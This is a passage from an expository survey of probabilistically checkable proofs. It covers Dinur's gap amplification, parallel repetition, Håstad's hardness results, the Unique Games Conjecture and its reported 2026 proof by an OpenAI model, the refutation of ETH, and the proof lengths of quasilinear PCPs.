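A verifier that checked 100 edges along a walk in the ordinary way would have to read 101 symbols. To avoid this, the prover writes a much larger symbol at each vertex, with a value for every vertex within t/2 steps. Dinur calls these values the vertex's "opinions" about its neighbours. For every t-step walk, the new graph has an edge between the two ends of the walk. Its constraint holds if the values at both ends agree wherever they overlap and satisfy all the old constraints in the two neighbourhoods. Together, these neighbourhoods cover the whole walk,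 so the verifier needs to read only two symbols.

With d = 8, t = 4 and an old alphabet of eight symbols, each vertex's new symbol gives values for up to 64 vertices and takes 192 bits. The list of constraints becomes 512 times as long.

A cheating prover can write contradictory opinions. To show that this does not help enough, Dinur looks at the most popular opinion about each vertex v among the vertices where a random t/2-step walk from v might end. These popular opinions form an ordinary assignment, so they break at least the original fraction of edges. Suppose a walk crosses one of these broken edges, from u to v, near its middle. If the start of the walk has the popular opinion about u and its end has the popular opinion about v, the new constraint fails. The most popular of eight values has a share of at least 1/8, and the two ends are independent once the edge is fixed, so both ends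 have the popular opinions with at least a constant probability.

Dinur's argument counts only broken edges within about √t steps of the middle, because the popularity of an opinion depends on the length of the walk, so it shows that the gap grows by a factor proportional to √t. Jaikumar Radhakrishnan found a version that gains a factor proportional to t, in which the walk stops after each step with probability 1/t. Radhakrishnan and Sudan show that whenever such a walk crosses a broken edge, the verifier rejects with probability above 1/8, however large the old alphabet was. If the popular opinions have only a small share, the two ends often contradict each other, so the verifier rejects. *Probabilistically checkable proofs for the Existential Theory of the Reals* (2026) needs a bound that does not depend on the alphabet, because it adapts the construction to variables that can be any real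 number.

### Shrinking the alphabet

The symbols are now large, and they would grow enormously in every round if left alone. Dinur shrinks them by composition, as in the algebraic proof. She encodes each large symbol with an error-correcting code and checks each constraint with a small PCP of proximity.

This isn't circular, even though it uses a PCP to construct a PCP, because each inner claim is about only two symbols of constant size. The inner proof can therefore be extremely inefficient and still lengthen the list by at most a constant factor. The Hadamard-based checker is good enough. Dinur uses the even longer Long Code, which has an entry for every possible yes-or-no function of the message. For a message of four bits it has 65,536 entries, and for five bits about 4.3 billion. Once a suitable inner PCP is known to exist, a program could even find one by exhaustive search.

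Composition lowers the gap by a factor that must not depend on the size of the symbols. Radhakrishnan and Sudan calculate that a simple translation of k-bit symbols into short constraints could divide the gap by 3·2²ᵏ⁺². Since k grows exponentially with the length of the walks, this step would reduce the gap far more than longer walks had increased it. With an error-correcting code, the encodings of two symbols that break a constraint differ from those of every acceptable pair in a constant fraction of positions. The inner verifier therefore rejects them with a constant probability, whatever k is.

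The inner verifier reads three bits. To get back to two queries, the prover adds a symbol containing all three bits for each possible inner test. Each new constraint compares this symbol with one of the three bits in its original place and checks that the test accepts. The alphabet again has eight symbols.

| Step | Number of constraints | Alphabet | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| split variables into copies | grows by a constant factor | unchanged | shrinks by a constant factor |
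| add an expander | grows by a constant factor | unchanged | shrinks by a constant factor |
| replace edges by t-step walks | grows by a factor of dᵗ⁻¹ | from 8 symbols to 8 to the power d^(t/2) | grows by a factor proportional to √t or t |
| compose with a small PCP | grows by a factor that depends on t | back to 8 symbols | shrinks by a factor that does not depend on t |

The walk length t can be chosen last, once the losses from the other steps are known. If those steps together reduce the gap to a hundredth of its size, for instance, the walks have to be long enough to multiply it by 200, so that the gap doubles overall.

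### A million constraints in 17 rounds

Suppose a constraint graph has 2²⁰ (about a million) constraints, and the best assignment breaks only one. Suppose also that each round exactly doubles the gap and multiplies the number of constraints by 1,000.

| Rounds | Gap | Random checks needed to expose the false claim with probability 1/2 | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2⁻²⁰ | about 727,000 | 10⁶ |
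| 5 | 2⁻¹⁵ | about 22,700 | 10²¹ |
| 10 | 2⁻¹⁰ | 710 | 10³⁶ |
| 15 | 2⁻⁵ | 22 | 10⁵¹ |
| 17 | 1/8 | 6 | 10⁵⁷ |

The final list is very long, but its length is polynomial. Starting with m constraints, the construction needs fewer than log₂ m rounds. With a factor of 1,000 per round, the list grows by a factor of less than 1,000 to the power log₂ m, which is less than m¹⁰, so the final list has fewer than m¹¹ constraints. If the factor per round grew with m, even as slowly as log m, the total would no longer be polynomial.

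The proven constants are much worse. Radhakrishnan and Sudan's bound for the walk step is a factor of t/(512(1 + d²/h²)). With d = 10 and h = 1, a walk needs more than 51,712 steps before the guaranteed gap grows at all, and the number of such walks has more than 50,000 digits. In *Zero Knowledge for Free up to Linear Query Bounds*, Park and Fan (2026) find that with the constants of Dinur's analysis, the final verifier makes at least 10¹³ queries because the guaranteed gap stops growing before it reaches 10⁻¹². A list of a million constraints starts with a gap of about 10⁻⁶, so the theorem does not guarantee any improvement for it.

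### Why the gap stops growing

Once the gap is about 1/t, a typical t-step walk already crosses a broken edge. Crossing several does not make the verifier reject much more often, while the other steps of each round still reduce the gap. The gap therefore levels off where the gain equals the losses.

Longer walks do not remove this limit. *Gap Amplification Fails Below 1/2* (Bogdanov, 2005) gives an example with two colours in which the ends of each edge must have different colours. The network is an expander without short cycles, and every colouring breaks nearly half of the edges. Around any vertex, however, the network looks like a tree, which has exactly two correct colourings, one the reverse of the other. The prover tosses a coin at each vertex to choose which of the two to write down as that vertex's opinions. The opinions at the two ends of a walk then agree half of the time, and when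 they do, they satisfy every constraint in both neighbourhoods. So the gap after the walk step is at most 1/2, for every t.

*Agreement theorems for high dimensional expanders in the small soundness regime* (2023) traces the problem to covers, which are larger networks that look the same as the original in every small neighbourhood. In Bogdanov's example, the cover has two copies of each vertex, and every edge joins the first copy of one vertex to the second copy of another. Two colours are therefore enough for the cover, though not for the original. High-dimensional expanders are built from triangles and larger pieces as well as edges, and some have no such covers. *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX* (2024) uses high-dimensional expanders to construct two-query PCPs of quasilinear length with a soundness error as close to 0 as desired.

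### Parallel repetition

A verifier can reduce its error by repeating its test, but every repetition adds two queries. Parallel repetition keeps the number of queries at two. The verifier picks k random constraints and reads one large symbol containing the values at their k first positions, then another containing the values at their k second positions. It accepts if all k constraints hold. The resulting error can be larger than the sᵏ one might expect when a single test has error s.

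Radhakrishnan and Sudan give an example where the error rises instead. The verifier tosses one coin. On heads, it reads positions 1 and 2 and accepts if position 2 contains a 1. On tails, it reads positions 2 and 3 and accepts if position 2 contains a 0. The error is 1/2, since position 2 cannot contain both a 1 and a 0.

Suppose the verifier now runs this test twice in parallel. The pair of first positions contains only 1s and 2s, and the pair of second positions contains only 2s and 3s. Unless a pair is (2, 2), the prover can tell whether it holds first or second positions and give the right value for every 2 in it. The prover fails for only one of the four possible coin results, so the error is 3/4 instead of 1/4. With k parallel tests, the error is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ.

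This trick works only if both queries go to the same table. Ran Raz proved in 1995 that if the two queries go to separate tables, the error does fall exponentially with k, at a rate that depends on the original error and the size of the alphabet. Any two-query verifier can be converted to use separate tables, though this shrinks the gap by a constant factor.

The drawback is that k parallel tests turn m constraints into mᵏ. Reducing the error from 7/8 to below 1% would take 35 parallel tests even if the errors multiplied exactly. This growth is acceptable once, at the end, because k is constant and the length stays polynomial, but it would not be acceptable in each of Dinur's rounds. *Gap Amplification for Local Hamiltonians with Combinatorial Soundness* (2026) describes the amplification steps in proofs of the PCP theorem as versions of parallel repetition that use fewer coin tosses, for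 instance by walking on an expander. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian had shown in 1995 that no general method can reduce the number of coin tosses in parallel repetition, but Dinur notes that their result concerns a different range of errors. *Derandomized Parallel Repetition via Structured PCPs* later reduced the number by first giving the constraint graph a linear structure, and obtained two-query PCPs whose error approaches 0 as the claims grow.

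Parallel repetition is harder to analyse with more than two tables. *An Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition via CSP Inverse Theorems* (Bhangale, Braverman and Khot, 2025) gives a new proof for two tables that also covers many cases with three, although its bounds are weaker than Raz's. *Parallel Repetition for k-Player XOR Games* (2026) proves that the error falls exponentially for any number of tables if the verifier checks only the sum of the answers.

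### The algebraic route and Dinur's route

Both routes use error-correcting codes and composition, but on very different scales.

| | Algebraic proof of 1992 | Dinur's proof |
|---|---|---|
| source of the gap | one large encoding of the whole assignment | about log₂ m small amplifications |
| codes | low-degree polynomials, then the Hadamard code | codes for single symbols of constant size |
| compositions | two | one in each round |
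| inner claims | grow with the original claim | constant size |
| main difficulty | reducing the number of bits the verifier reads | showing that contradictory opinions do not help the prover |

Dinur's method does not need the sum check, the line test or the curves that bundle many queries into one. Goldreich notes that its compositions need no such preparation. But the method does need expanders, and a new composition every time the gap doubles.

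On its own, Dinur's method gives proofs of polynomial length with a very large exponent. To get short proofs, Dinur combined it with an algebraic PCP by Ben-Sasson and Sudan that was only slightly longer than an ordinary proof, but whose verifier read a power of log n bits. Converting this PCP to two queries reduces the gap to about 1/(log n)ᶜ for some constant c, and restoring a constant gap takes about c · log₂ log₂ n rounds. If n is 2⁶⁴ and c is 2, that is 12 rounds instead of 64. The final proof has length n times a power of log n. Park and Fan still finish their construction this way. Their PCPs are also zero-knowledge, meaning that a verifier who reads a limited number of positions learns nothing except that the claim is true. Dinur's amplification preserves this property because each bit it produces depends on only a few symbols of the earlier proof.

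A small error is easier to get with the algebraic approach, because a larger field directly lowers the error, though it also makes the symbols larger. Dinur's amplification stops at a constant gap, and lowering the error further requires parallel repetition or high-dimensional expanders.

It is less clear which proof is simpler. Radhakrishnan and Sudan called Dinur's "dramatically simple" in 2006, when the alternative was the 1992 proof. Amireddy and colleagues, who have since simplified the algebraic proof, consider the two approaches too different to compare easily. Park and Fan had to correct six points in the printed version of Dinur's argument before using it, while the August 2026 algebraic proof has already been formalised in Lean.

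## Using the gap to show that approximation is hard

An approximation algorithm for a maximisation problem has ratio ρ if, on every input, the value of its solution is at least ρ times the maximum. For example, a MAX-3SAT algorithm with ratio 0.9 satisfies at least 9,000 clauses whenever the best assignment satisfies 10,000. For a minimisation problem, ρ is above 1 and the value of the solution is at most ρ times the minimum.

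The counting argument for MAX-3SAT works for any problem with a gap. Suppose a polynomial-time program translates true claims into inputs with best value at least c, and false claims into inputs with best value at most s. A polynomial-time algorithm with a ratio above s/c would find a solution with value above s exactly when the claim is true, so P would equal NP. When such a translation exists, researchers call it NP-hard to approximate the problem within any ratio above s/c. These results all depend on P and NP being different, which was still unproven on 3 December 2026, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog, Computational Complexity.

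The results are also about the worst case. They rule out an algorithm that reaches the ratio on every input, but an algorithm may still do much better on most inputs that people care about. For instance, a random 3SAT formula with three clauses per variable almost always has a satisfying assignment, and simple algorithms usually find one.

### From a verifier to a clique

The 1991 clique result uses a graph that a program can build from any PCP verifier. The graph has one point for each pair consisting of a sequence of coin tosses and a pattern of answers that the verifier would accept after those tosses. Two points are linked if their patterns agree on every proof position they share.

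For example, the graph for the parity of 10110 has 12 points, because two of the seven constraints, s₀ = 0 and s₅ = 0, accept one pattern each and the other five accept two each. The assignment 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 satisfies every constraint except s₅ = 0. The six points that record its values on the satisfied constraints are all linked to each other, so they form a clique. No clique has seven points, because the claim is false and so no assignment satisfies all seven constraints.

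In general,

**size of the largest clique = number of coin sequences × highest acceptance probability**

Any proof gives a clique with one point for each coin sequence on which the verifier accepts it. Conversely, any clique contains at most one point per coin sequence, since two different patterns for the same positions disagree somewhere. Its points all agree, so they describe part of a single proof, and the verifier accepts that proof on all of their coin sequences.

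A verifier that flips c·log₂ n coins, makes q queries and has soundness error 1/2 gives a graph with at most nᶜ·2^q points. The graph's largest clique has nᶜ points if the claim is true and at most nᶜ/2 if it is false. Running the verifier ten times increases this factor of 2 to 1,024, and the graph stays polynomial in size for any constant number of runs. So no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the size of the largest clique within any constant factor unless P = NP.

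For the ratio to grow with the graph, the verifier must run about log n times. Flipping fresh coins for each run would make the graph too large, but a random walk on an expander can supply the coins with only a constant number of new flips per run. This gives a ratio of N^δ for a graph with N points and some constant δ > 0. Johan Håstad and later David Zuckerman strengthened the result, showing that it is NP-hard to tell whether a graph's largest clique has at least N^0.99 points or at most N^0.01. The same holds for exponents as close to 1 and 0 as desired.

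### Håstad's three bits

Håstad's three-query verifier of 1997 only checks whether the sum of three bits is even or, for some coin tosses, odd. It starts from a two-query PCP with separate tables and a very small soundness error, which parallel repetition provides. In each constraint, a symbol x from one table determines the symbol y = π(x) that the other table must contain. The prover writes every symbol in the Long Code, with one entry for each yes-or-no function. The verifier then does the following:

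- It picks a random constraint, a random function f of y and a random function g of x.
- It computes the function h(x) = f(π(x)) + g(x) modulo 2, and flips each value of h with probability ε.
- It reads the entries for f, g and h and accepts if they add up to 0 modulo 2.

In a correct proof, the three entries are the values of the functions at the encoded symbols. They add up to 0 unless the verifier flipped h at x, so the verifier accepts with probability 1 − ε.

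The flips defeat a prover who encodes many symbols at once by writing in each entry the sum of the function's values at k different symbols. Such a table is linear, and without the flips it could pass every time. With them, it passes with probability

**½(1 + (1 − 2ε)ᵏ)**

If ε is 1%, a single symbol passes 99% of the time, but a sum over 101 symbols passes only about 56.5% of the time. A table of zeros is a sum over no symbols, so it would still pass. To prevent this, the prover stores only one entry for each pair of a function and its opposite, and the verifier flips the stored bit when it needs the other entry. This is why some tests require a sum over an odd number of symbols.

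Håstad used Fourier analysis, as in the linearity test, to show that tables that pass the three-bit test noticeably more than half of the time must resemble sums over only a few symbols. Choosing one of those symbols at random for each position would then satisfy more of the original constraints than their small soundness error allows. The soundness error of the three-bit test can therefore be made as close to 1/2 as desired.

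Each test is a linear equation in three bits. So it is NP-hard to distinguish a system in which some assignment satisfies 99% of the equations from one in which no assignment satisfies more than 51%, even though a random assignment satisfies half of them on average. The problem would be easy if the 99% were 100%, because Gaussian elimination quickly decides whether all the equations can hold at once.

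The result for MAX-3SAT follows from the translation of a parity test into four clauses, exactly one of which fails when the test fails. With 20,000 equations there are 80,000 clauses:

| | Equations satisfied | Clauses satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| true claim | at least 19,800 | at least 79,800 |
| false claim | at most 10,200 | at most 70,200 |

An algorithm with ratio 0.88 would satisfy at least 70,224 clauses for a true claim, so it would distinguish the two cases. Making ε smaller brings the limit as close to 7/8 as desired.

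A random assignment satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average if each clause has three different variables, and an algorithm can guarantee this fraction by fixing the variables one at a time, always choosing the value that leaves the higher average. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an even slightly better approximation ratio on every formula unless P = NP. Using a different verifier, Håstad proved the same limit for satisfiable formulas.

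Set cover also has an exact threshold. The input is a collection of sets containing n elements in total, and the goal is to cover every element with as few sets as possible. The greedy algorithm repeatedly takes the set that covers the most uncovered elements. If the best solution uses k sets, each step covers at least 1/k of the remaining elements, so the algorithm uses at most about k·ln n sets. This is a ratio of ln n to the best solution, or about 14 for a million elements. In 1998, Uriel Feige showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a ratio of (1 − ε)·ln n for any constant ε > 0, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. Irit Dinur and David Steurer later proved this assuming only P ≠ NP.

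### Max-Cut, Vertex Cover and colouring

For other well-known problems, Håstad's method left a wide space between the best algorithms and the best hardness proofs.

The goal of Max-Cut is to split the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A random split cuts half of the links on average. Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a much better algorithm in 1995. It first places the points on a high-dimensional sphere, with linked points as far apart as possible, and then cuts the sphere with a random plane through its centre. A link whose ends are separated by an angle θ gets a score of (1 − cos θ)/2, and the total score is at least the size of the best cut. The plane cuts that link with probability θ/180°. The ratio of this probability to the score is lowest at about 133.6°, where the probability is 0.742 and the score is 0.845. The ratio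 there is about 0.878, so the algorithm cuts, on average, at least about 87.8% as many links as the best cut.

Vertex Cover asks for the smallest set of points that touches every link. An easy algorithm repeatedly takes both ends of any link not yet covered. The best solution must contain at least one end of each link the algorithm picks, so the algorithm uses at most twice as many points as necessary.

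For a network that has a colouring with three colours, the question is how many colours a fast algorithm needs. Fei, Minzer and Wang (2026), in *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness*, list what was known about all three problems before the results of autumn 2026:

| Problem | Best polynomial-time algorithms | NP-hard before | NP-hard now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Cut | ratio 0.878 | above 16/17, or 0.941 | above 0.878 |
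| Vertex Cover | ratio 2 | below √2, or 1.414 | below 2 |
| colouring a 3-colourable network of n points | slightly fewer than n^0.2 colours | 5 colours | any constant number |

### The Unique Games Conjecture

Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002 to explain why problems like these had resisted. A unique game is a list of constraints on two variables each, where every value of one variable is compatible with exactly one value of the other. Here is an example with values modulo 3:

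- y = x + 1
- z = y + 1
- x = z + 2

Following the constraints around the circle gives x = x + 1, so they cannot all hold, and the value is 2/3. An algorithm can easily decide whether all the constraints of a unique game can hold by trying each value for one variable and following the constraints from there. Khot conjectured that the problem becomes hard when a few constraints may fail: for every ε > 0 there is an alphabet for which it is NP-hard to distinguish games with value at least 1 − ε from games with value at most ε.

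One-to-one constraints are useful because a verifier can convert a position in one variable's table to the matching position in its neighbour's table just by renaming the symbols. In 2004, Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell used this to connect the conjecture to Max-Cut. Their prover writes each symbol in the Long Code, and the verifier reads two entries and accepts if they differ. If the positions are points and the tests are links between them, a proof splits the points into two groups.

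The verifier gets the second position by flipping each bit of the first position's address with probability 0.845. A table that encodes a single symbol passes with the same probability. Among tables that depend only slightly on each symbol, a majority vote has the highest probability of passing, about 0.742. These two probabilities are the numbers from the worst angle for the Goemans–Williamson algorithm, so the conjecture implies that the algorithm's ratio is the best possible.

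Khot and Oded Regev showed that the conjecture also implies that 2 is the best ratio for Vertex Cover. In 2008, Prasad Raghavendra extended the Max-Cut result to every constraint satisfaction problem. If the conjecture holds, semidefinite programming, the method behind the sphere placement, gives the best ratio that any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve for each of these problems.

The strongest evidence for the Unique Games Conjecture before 2026 was the 2-to-2 theorem, which Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra completed in 2018, building on joint work with Dinur and Kindler. In a 2-to-2 game, each constraint groups the values of its two variables into pairs and matches the pairs, and either value in one pair is compatible with either value in the matching pair. The theorem gives the conjectured gap, from 1 − ε to ε, for these looser constraints. The values in two matching pairs can be matched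 one to one in two ways. Replacing each constraint with both versions produces a unique game, and an assignment that satisfied the original constraint satisfies exactly one of the two. It is therefore NP-hard to distinguish unique games with value about 1/2 from those with value at most ε. The theorem also gave the √2 bound for Vertex Cover.

### The proof of 2026

An internal OpenAI model proved the conjecture, and OpenAI published the proof on 6 October 2026. For every ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, the proof gives a polynomial-time translation from 3SAT to unique games over a fixed alphabet. Satisfiable formulas become games with value at least 1 − ε, and unsatisfiable formulas become games with value at most δ. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, reports that the accompanying Lean proof has 475 files and covers the full statement. It includes proofs of the PCP theorem (by a method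 like Dinur's), Håstad's theorem on linear equations, and the main geometric theorem behind the 2-to-2 result.

The new ingredient is a code with a noise test. Xie, whose description comes from AI readings of the manuscript, calls it a "latent alphabet gadget". The code encodes an ℓ-bit symbol as a much longer string, and a nonlinear rule C recovers the symbol. The verifier adds noise designed so that it rarely changes the symbol C recovers, so correct proofs almost always pass. But any family of linear functions that carries enough independent information about the symbol is changed by the noise at least one time in eight.

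This noise has the same purpose as Håstad's flips, which barely affect a single symbol but expose complicated sums. Once the noise has excluded the complicated linear combinations, the geometric theorem from the 2-to-2 proof can handle the simple ones. In 2018, Boaz Barak, Pravesh Kothari and David Steurer proposed higher-degree tests for this purpose, but could not compose them with the rest of a PCP. The new proof keeps the earlier test and changes the noise.

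The code starts from the map that sends (x₁, x₂, x₃) to (x₂x₃, x₁x₃, x₁x₂) over a finite field, and nests blocks of this kind inside one another. As the permitted noise shrinks, the alphabet size and the exponent in the translation's polynomial time bound both grow like a tower of powers 2^(2^(2^…)). A large exponent was expected, because in 2010 Sanjeev Arora, Barak and Steurer had found an algorithm for unique games that takes much less than exponential time. If the exponent were small, that algorithm would solve 3SAT far faster than researchers think possible.

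Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, read the manuscript on the evening of its release. In messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she called the construction a "completely new bizarre code with a noise test" and said it was neither the Long Code nor a known shorter version of it. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's Astra model for reasonable statements about the noise test, it had to assemble them from all over the paper. She still thinks there may be a proof that uses a more natural code based on half-spaces.

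Aaronson wrote on 7 October that people had apparently understood almost none of the released proofs so far. The Lean proof lets mathematicians be confident that the theorem is true before they understand why. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls giving up on fully understanding the original proof of the PCP theorem, and mentions Dinur's as the best-known case of a better proof found later. By 8 November, Gasarch was joking about the change of name in Computational Complexity's *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book* (2026), where he breaks off in the middle of "Conjecture" to say "Theorem".

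The same release has direct proofs for the main applications. According to the abstracts in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), these proofs start from established PCP results and show that it is NP-hard to beat the Goemans–Williamson ratio for Max-Cut or the factor of two for Vertex Cover, even on unweighted networks. Both thresholds also follow from the Unique Games theorem through earlier human proofs, so neither depends on the direct proofs.

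### A human proof three weeks earlier

Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) recounts that on 11 September Minzer heard rumours that OpenAI had a proof. Three days later, Fei and colleagues posted a proof that it is NP-hard to distinguish 4-to-1 games with value 1 from those with value at most ε. In a 4-to-1 game, four values of one variable are compatible with each value of the other.

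Value 1 matters for colouring because a single badly coloured link makes a colouring invalid. The Unique Games theorem cannot provide it, since unique games with value 1 are easy to recognise. The 4-to-1 theorem implies that, for any constant k, it is NP-hard to colour a 3-colourable network with k colours.

The 2-to-2 proof starts from Håstad's linear equations, which already lose perfect completeness. Fei and colleagues start instead from quadratic equations, for which a correct proof can always pass. Their only test for making constraints 4-to-1 works with linear equations, so they added an intermediate PCP that uses a table of products to make the quadratic equations linear, much as the Hadamard-based checker does. OpenAI's October release also includes a paper on perfect completeness for 2-to-1 games, a stricter kind of constraint.

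### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Some approximation results assumed more than P ≠ NP. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, was that every algorithm for 3SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that disproves it. The algorithm takes about

**2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))**

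steps, and the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c. Anthropic published its own disproof soon afterwards. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's result has a Lean proof, though of a slightly weaker bound. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses a bound that is still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. In late November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass gave an elementary proof in 18 pages, as Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports.

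The improvement appears only for inputs far too large for any computer. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, while the observable universe has about 2^266 atoms.

The new algorithm still takes far more than polynomial time, so the disproof does not affect the PCP theorem or the NP-hardness results for clique, MAX-3SAT, set cover, Max-Cut and Vertex Cover. It does affect more precise results about how much time an approximation takes, and results whose translation from 3SAT makes the input grow faster than any polynomial.

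In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) recover many of these results from an older assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. They show that this hypothesis is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, for any constant ε > 0. The new algorithms do not contradict the hypothesis, because for large enough n their exponent is larger than, for example, n^0.99.

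For MAX-3SAT with m clauses, the older assumption implies that beating some constant approximation ratio takes more than 2^(m^(1−ε)) steps. The proof uses Dinur's short PCPs, which lengthen a formula only by a factor that is a power of the logarithm of its length. The exponential hypothesis gives a slightly higher bound.

Another example is Densest k-Subgraph, the problem of choosing k points of a network with as many links among them as possible. Pasin Manurangsi had shown under the exponential hypothesis that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a ratio of n^(1/(log log n)^c), for some constant c. The day after OpenAI's announcement, he posted a revised version, *Almost-Polynomial Ratio Almost-ETH-Hardness of Approximating Densest k-Subgraph* (2016), with a weaker assumption. According to Brunner and colleagues, the version that still holds rules out a ratio of 2^((log n)^(1−ε)), which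 is only slightly smaller.

Bounds that depend on the exact exponent are harder to recover. For the shortest round trip through n points in the plane, polynomial-time algorithms can get within a factor of 1 + ε for any fixed ε > 0, but the question is how quickly their running time must grow as ε shrinks. The best lower bounds assumed Gap-ETH, a stronger hypothesis that it takes exponential time even to distinguish satisfiable 3SAT formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a constant fraction of the clauses. Gap-ETH is false too, since an algorithm that solves 3SAT can also distinguish these two cases. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) lists this question as open again, along with the exact bound for the shortest network that connects a set of points when extra junctions are allowed.

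## Counting the cost in length and computing time

A translation that makes the input polynomially longer is good enough for a hardness result, but the added length matters to anyone who wants to check an actual computation with a PCP. They have to consider four separate quantities: the length of the encoded proof, the time to produce it, the time to verify it, and the number of queries.

A construction can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Håstad's verifier reads only three bits, but Harsha and Sudan point out in *Small PCPs with Low Query Complexity* that the length of its proofs is n to a power proportional to the number of queries in the 1992 proof, which was about a million. In 1994 Alexander Polishchuk and Daniel Spielman reduced the length to n^(1+ε) for any ε > 0. However, their verifier makes about 1/ε² times some multiple of that million queries, so ε = 0.1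 means reading at least about 100 million bits. Harsha and Sudan found a compromise, a verifier that reads 16 bits of a proof of length about n³.

### Powers of a logarithm

Eli Ben-Sasson and Madhu Sudan reduced the proof length to n times a power of log n by encoding the proof with a polynomial in one variable. If the polynomial's degree d is below an eighth of the number of points where it is evaluated, the table of its values is only eight times as long as the message. Testing such a table is harder, because any d + 1 values fit some polynomial of degree at most d, so a verifier that reads only the table must read more than d + 1 values to detect an error.

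The prover therefore adds a proof of proximity, constructed by splitting each exponent into two base-1,000 digits. For a degree below a million, x^472305 becomes u³⁰⁵v⁴⁷², with u = x and v = x¹⁰⁰⁰. This turns the original polynomial into one in two variables, with degree below 1,000 in each. Every row and column of its table of values is a one-variable polynomial, so the verifier can pick one at random and test it the same way. Repeating the step reduces the degree from a million to 1,000, then to about 32, then to about 6.

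Polynomials of degree n need about log₂ log₂ n such levels. If each level made the proof eight times as long, the total factor would be

**8^(log₂ log₂ n) = (log₂ n)³**

Dinur's amplification then brings the number of queries down to a constant, at the price of more logarithmic factors.

The exponent matters a great deal at realistic sizes. For a computation with a billion steps, log₂ n is about 30. Here is what happens to an ordinary proof with one bit per step, leaving out constant factors:

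| Length of the encoded proof | Factor | Size |
|---|---|---|
| n | 1 | 125 megabytes |
| n log n | 30 | 3.75 gigabytes |
| n (log n)² | 900 | 113 gigabytes |
| n (log n)³ | 27,000 | 3.4 terabytes |
| n (log n)⁵ | 24 million | 3 petabytes |

Researchers call all of these lengths except the first quasilinear. Polishchuk and Spielman's n^1.1 grows faster than any of them in the long run, but at a billion steps it is only 8 times n, and it does not overtake n log n until n is about 2⁵⁹.

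### Quasilinear proofs with a small error

Parallel repetition, applied k-fold, lowers the soundness error of a two-query verifier but raises the proof length to n^k. *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX*, by Mitali Bafna, Dor Minzer and Nikhil Vyas, constructs PCPs with small soundness error and length n(log n)^C for a constant C.

The prover writes down the values of groups of variables, and the verifier checks whether two overlapping groups agree on the variables they share. A million variables can form about 3 × 10⁵³ groups of ten, far too many to list. A high-dimensional expander gives a much smaller selection of groups for which this check is still a good test.

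But the constraints of an existing PCP may connect variables that never share a group. Bafna, Minzer and Vyas have the prover send each value through the network until it is next to the variable it has to match. The proof records what every vertex along the way received. A cheating prover can falsify some of these messages, so the three researchers use routes from the theory of fault-tolerant networks. If an adversary corrupts a small fraction of the links, only a proportional fraction of the messages arrive incorrectly, which preserves the gap.

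The exponent C depends on the error ε. According to Dikstein and colleagues, earlier bounds made C doubly exponential in a power of 1/ε, and their November 2026 theorem removes one of the two exponentials. Even then, if C were 2^(1/ε), an error of 10% would give C = 1,024, and 30^1,024 has more than 1,500 digits. They also report a newer two-query construction whose exponent is the same for every error, down to errors that shrink like one over a power of log n.

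Other quasilinear results of autumn 2026 concern zero-knowledge PCPs, whose length also depends on b, the number of positions that a curious verifier may read. *Zero-Knowledge PCPs of Quasilinear Size via Locally Simulatable Sheaf Codes* (Gur, Spooner and Zeilberger, 2026) achieves a length of T + b² for a computation with T steps, up to logarithmic factors. Park and Fan reduced this to T + b. When T is a billion and b is a million, T + b is about a thousand times smaller than T + b². *OpenAI Math Collection* also lists a quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD, a class of search problems that includes finding a Nash equilibrium.

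None of this is close to practical use. Park and Fan call the exponent of their logarithm "galactic". Their verifier makes 10¹³ queries, or 10,000 for every step of a billion-step computation, so repeating the computation would take much less computing.

### Has anyone reached linear length?

On 30 November 2026, Gay and Jeronimo published a PCP of length O(n log n) and described linear length as a fundamental open problem. At that time, nobody had constructed a PCP of length O(n) with a constant number of queries.

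The remaining factor of log n in Gay and Jeronimo's construction comes from the circuit's wiring, which amounts to a large rearrangement of values. They carry out the rearrangement by swapping neighbours in a sparse network over a number of rounds proportional to log n, and the prover records the whole table after each round. A linear-length PCP would need either a way to certify the rearrangement without that record or a shorter encoding of the record.

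The bound is for circuits, and a program with t steps becomes a circuit of size about t log t. The proof therefore has length about t(log t)², or about 900t for a billion steps, not counting the "astronomical" constant factors. The verifier also needs polynomial time to prepare the routes.

Linear length is possible if the verifier may read more. Kopparty, Meir and Stichtenoth, with Eli Ben-Sasson and Yohay Kaplan, achieved it with n^ε queries, which is about 32,000 for a computation of a billion steps when ε = 1/2. Linear length is also possible with a constant number of queries if the prover and the verifier may interact. Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues (2016) did this in three rounds. Ron-Zewi and Rothblum's *Local Proofs Approaching the Witness Length* (2021) brought the total message length close to the length of the ordinary proof for a large class of problems.

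### Interactive oracle proofs

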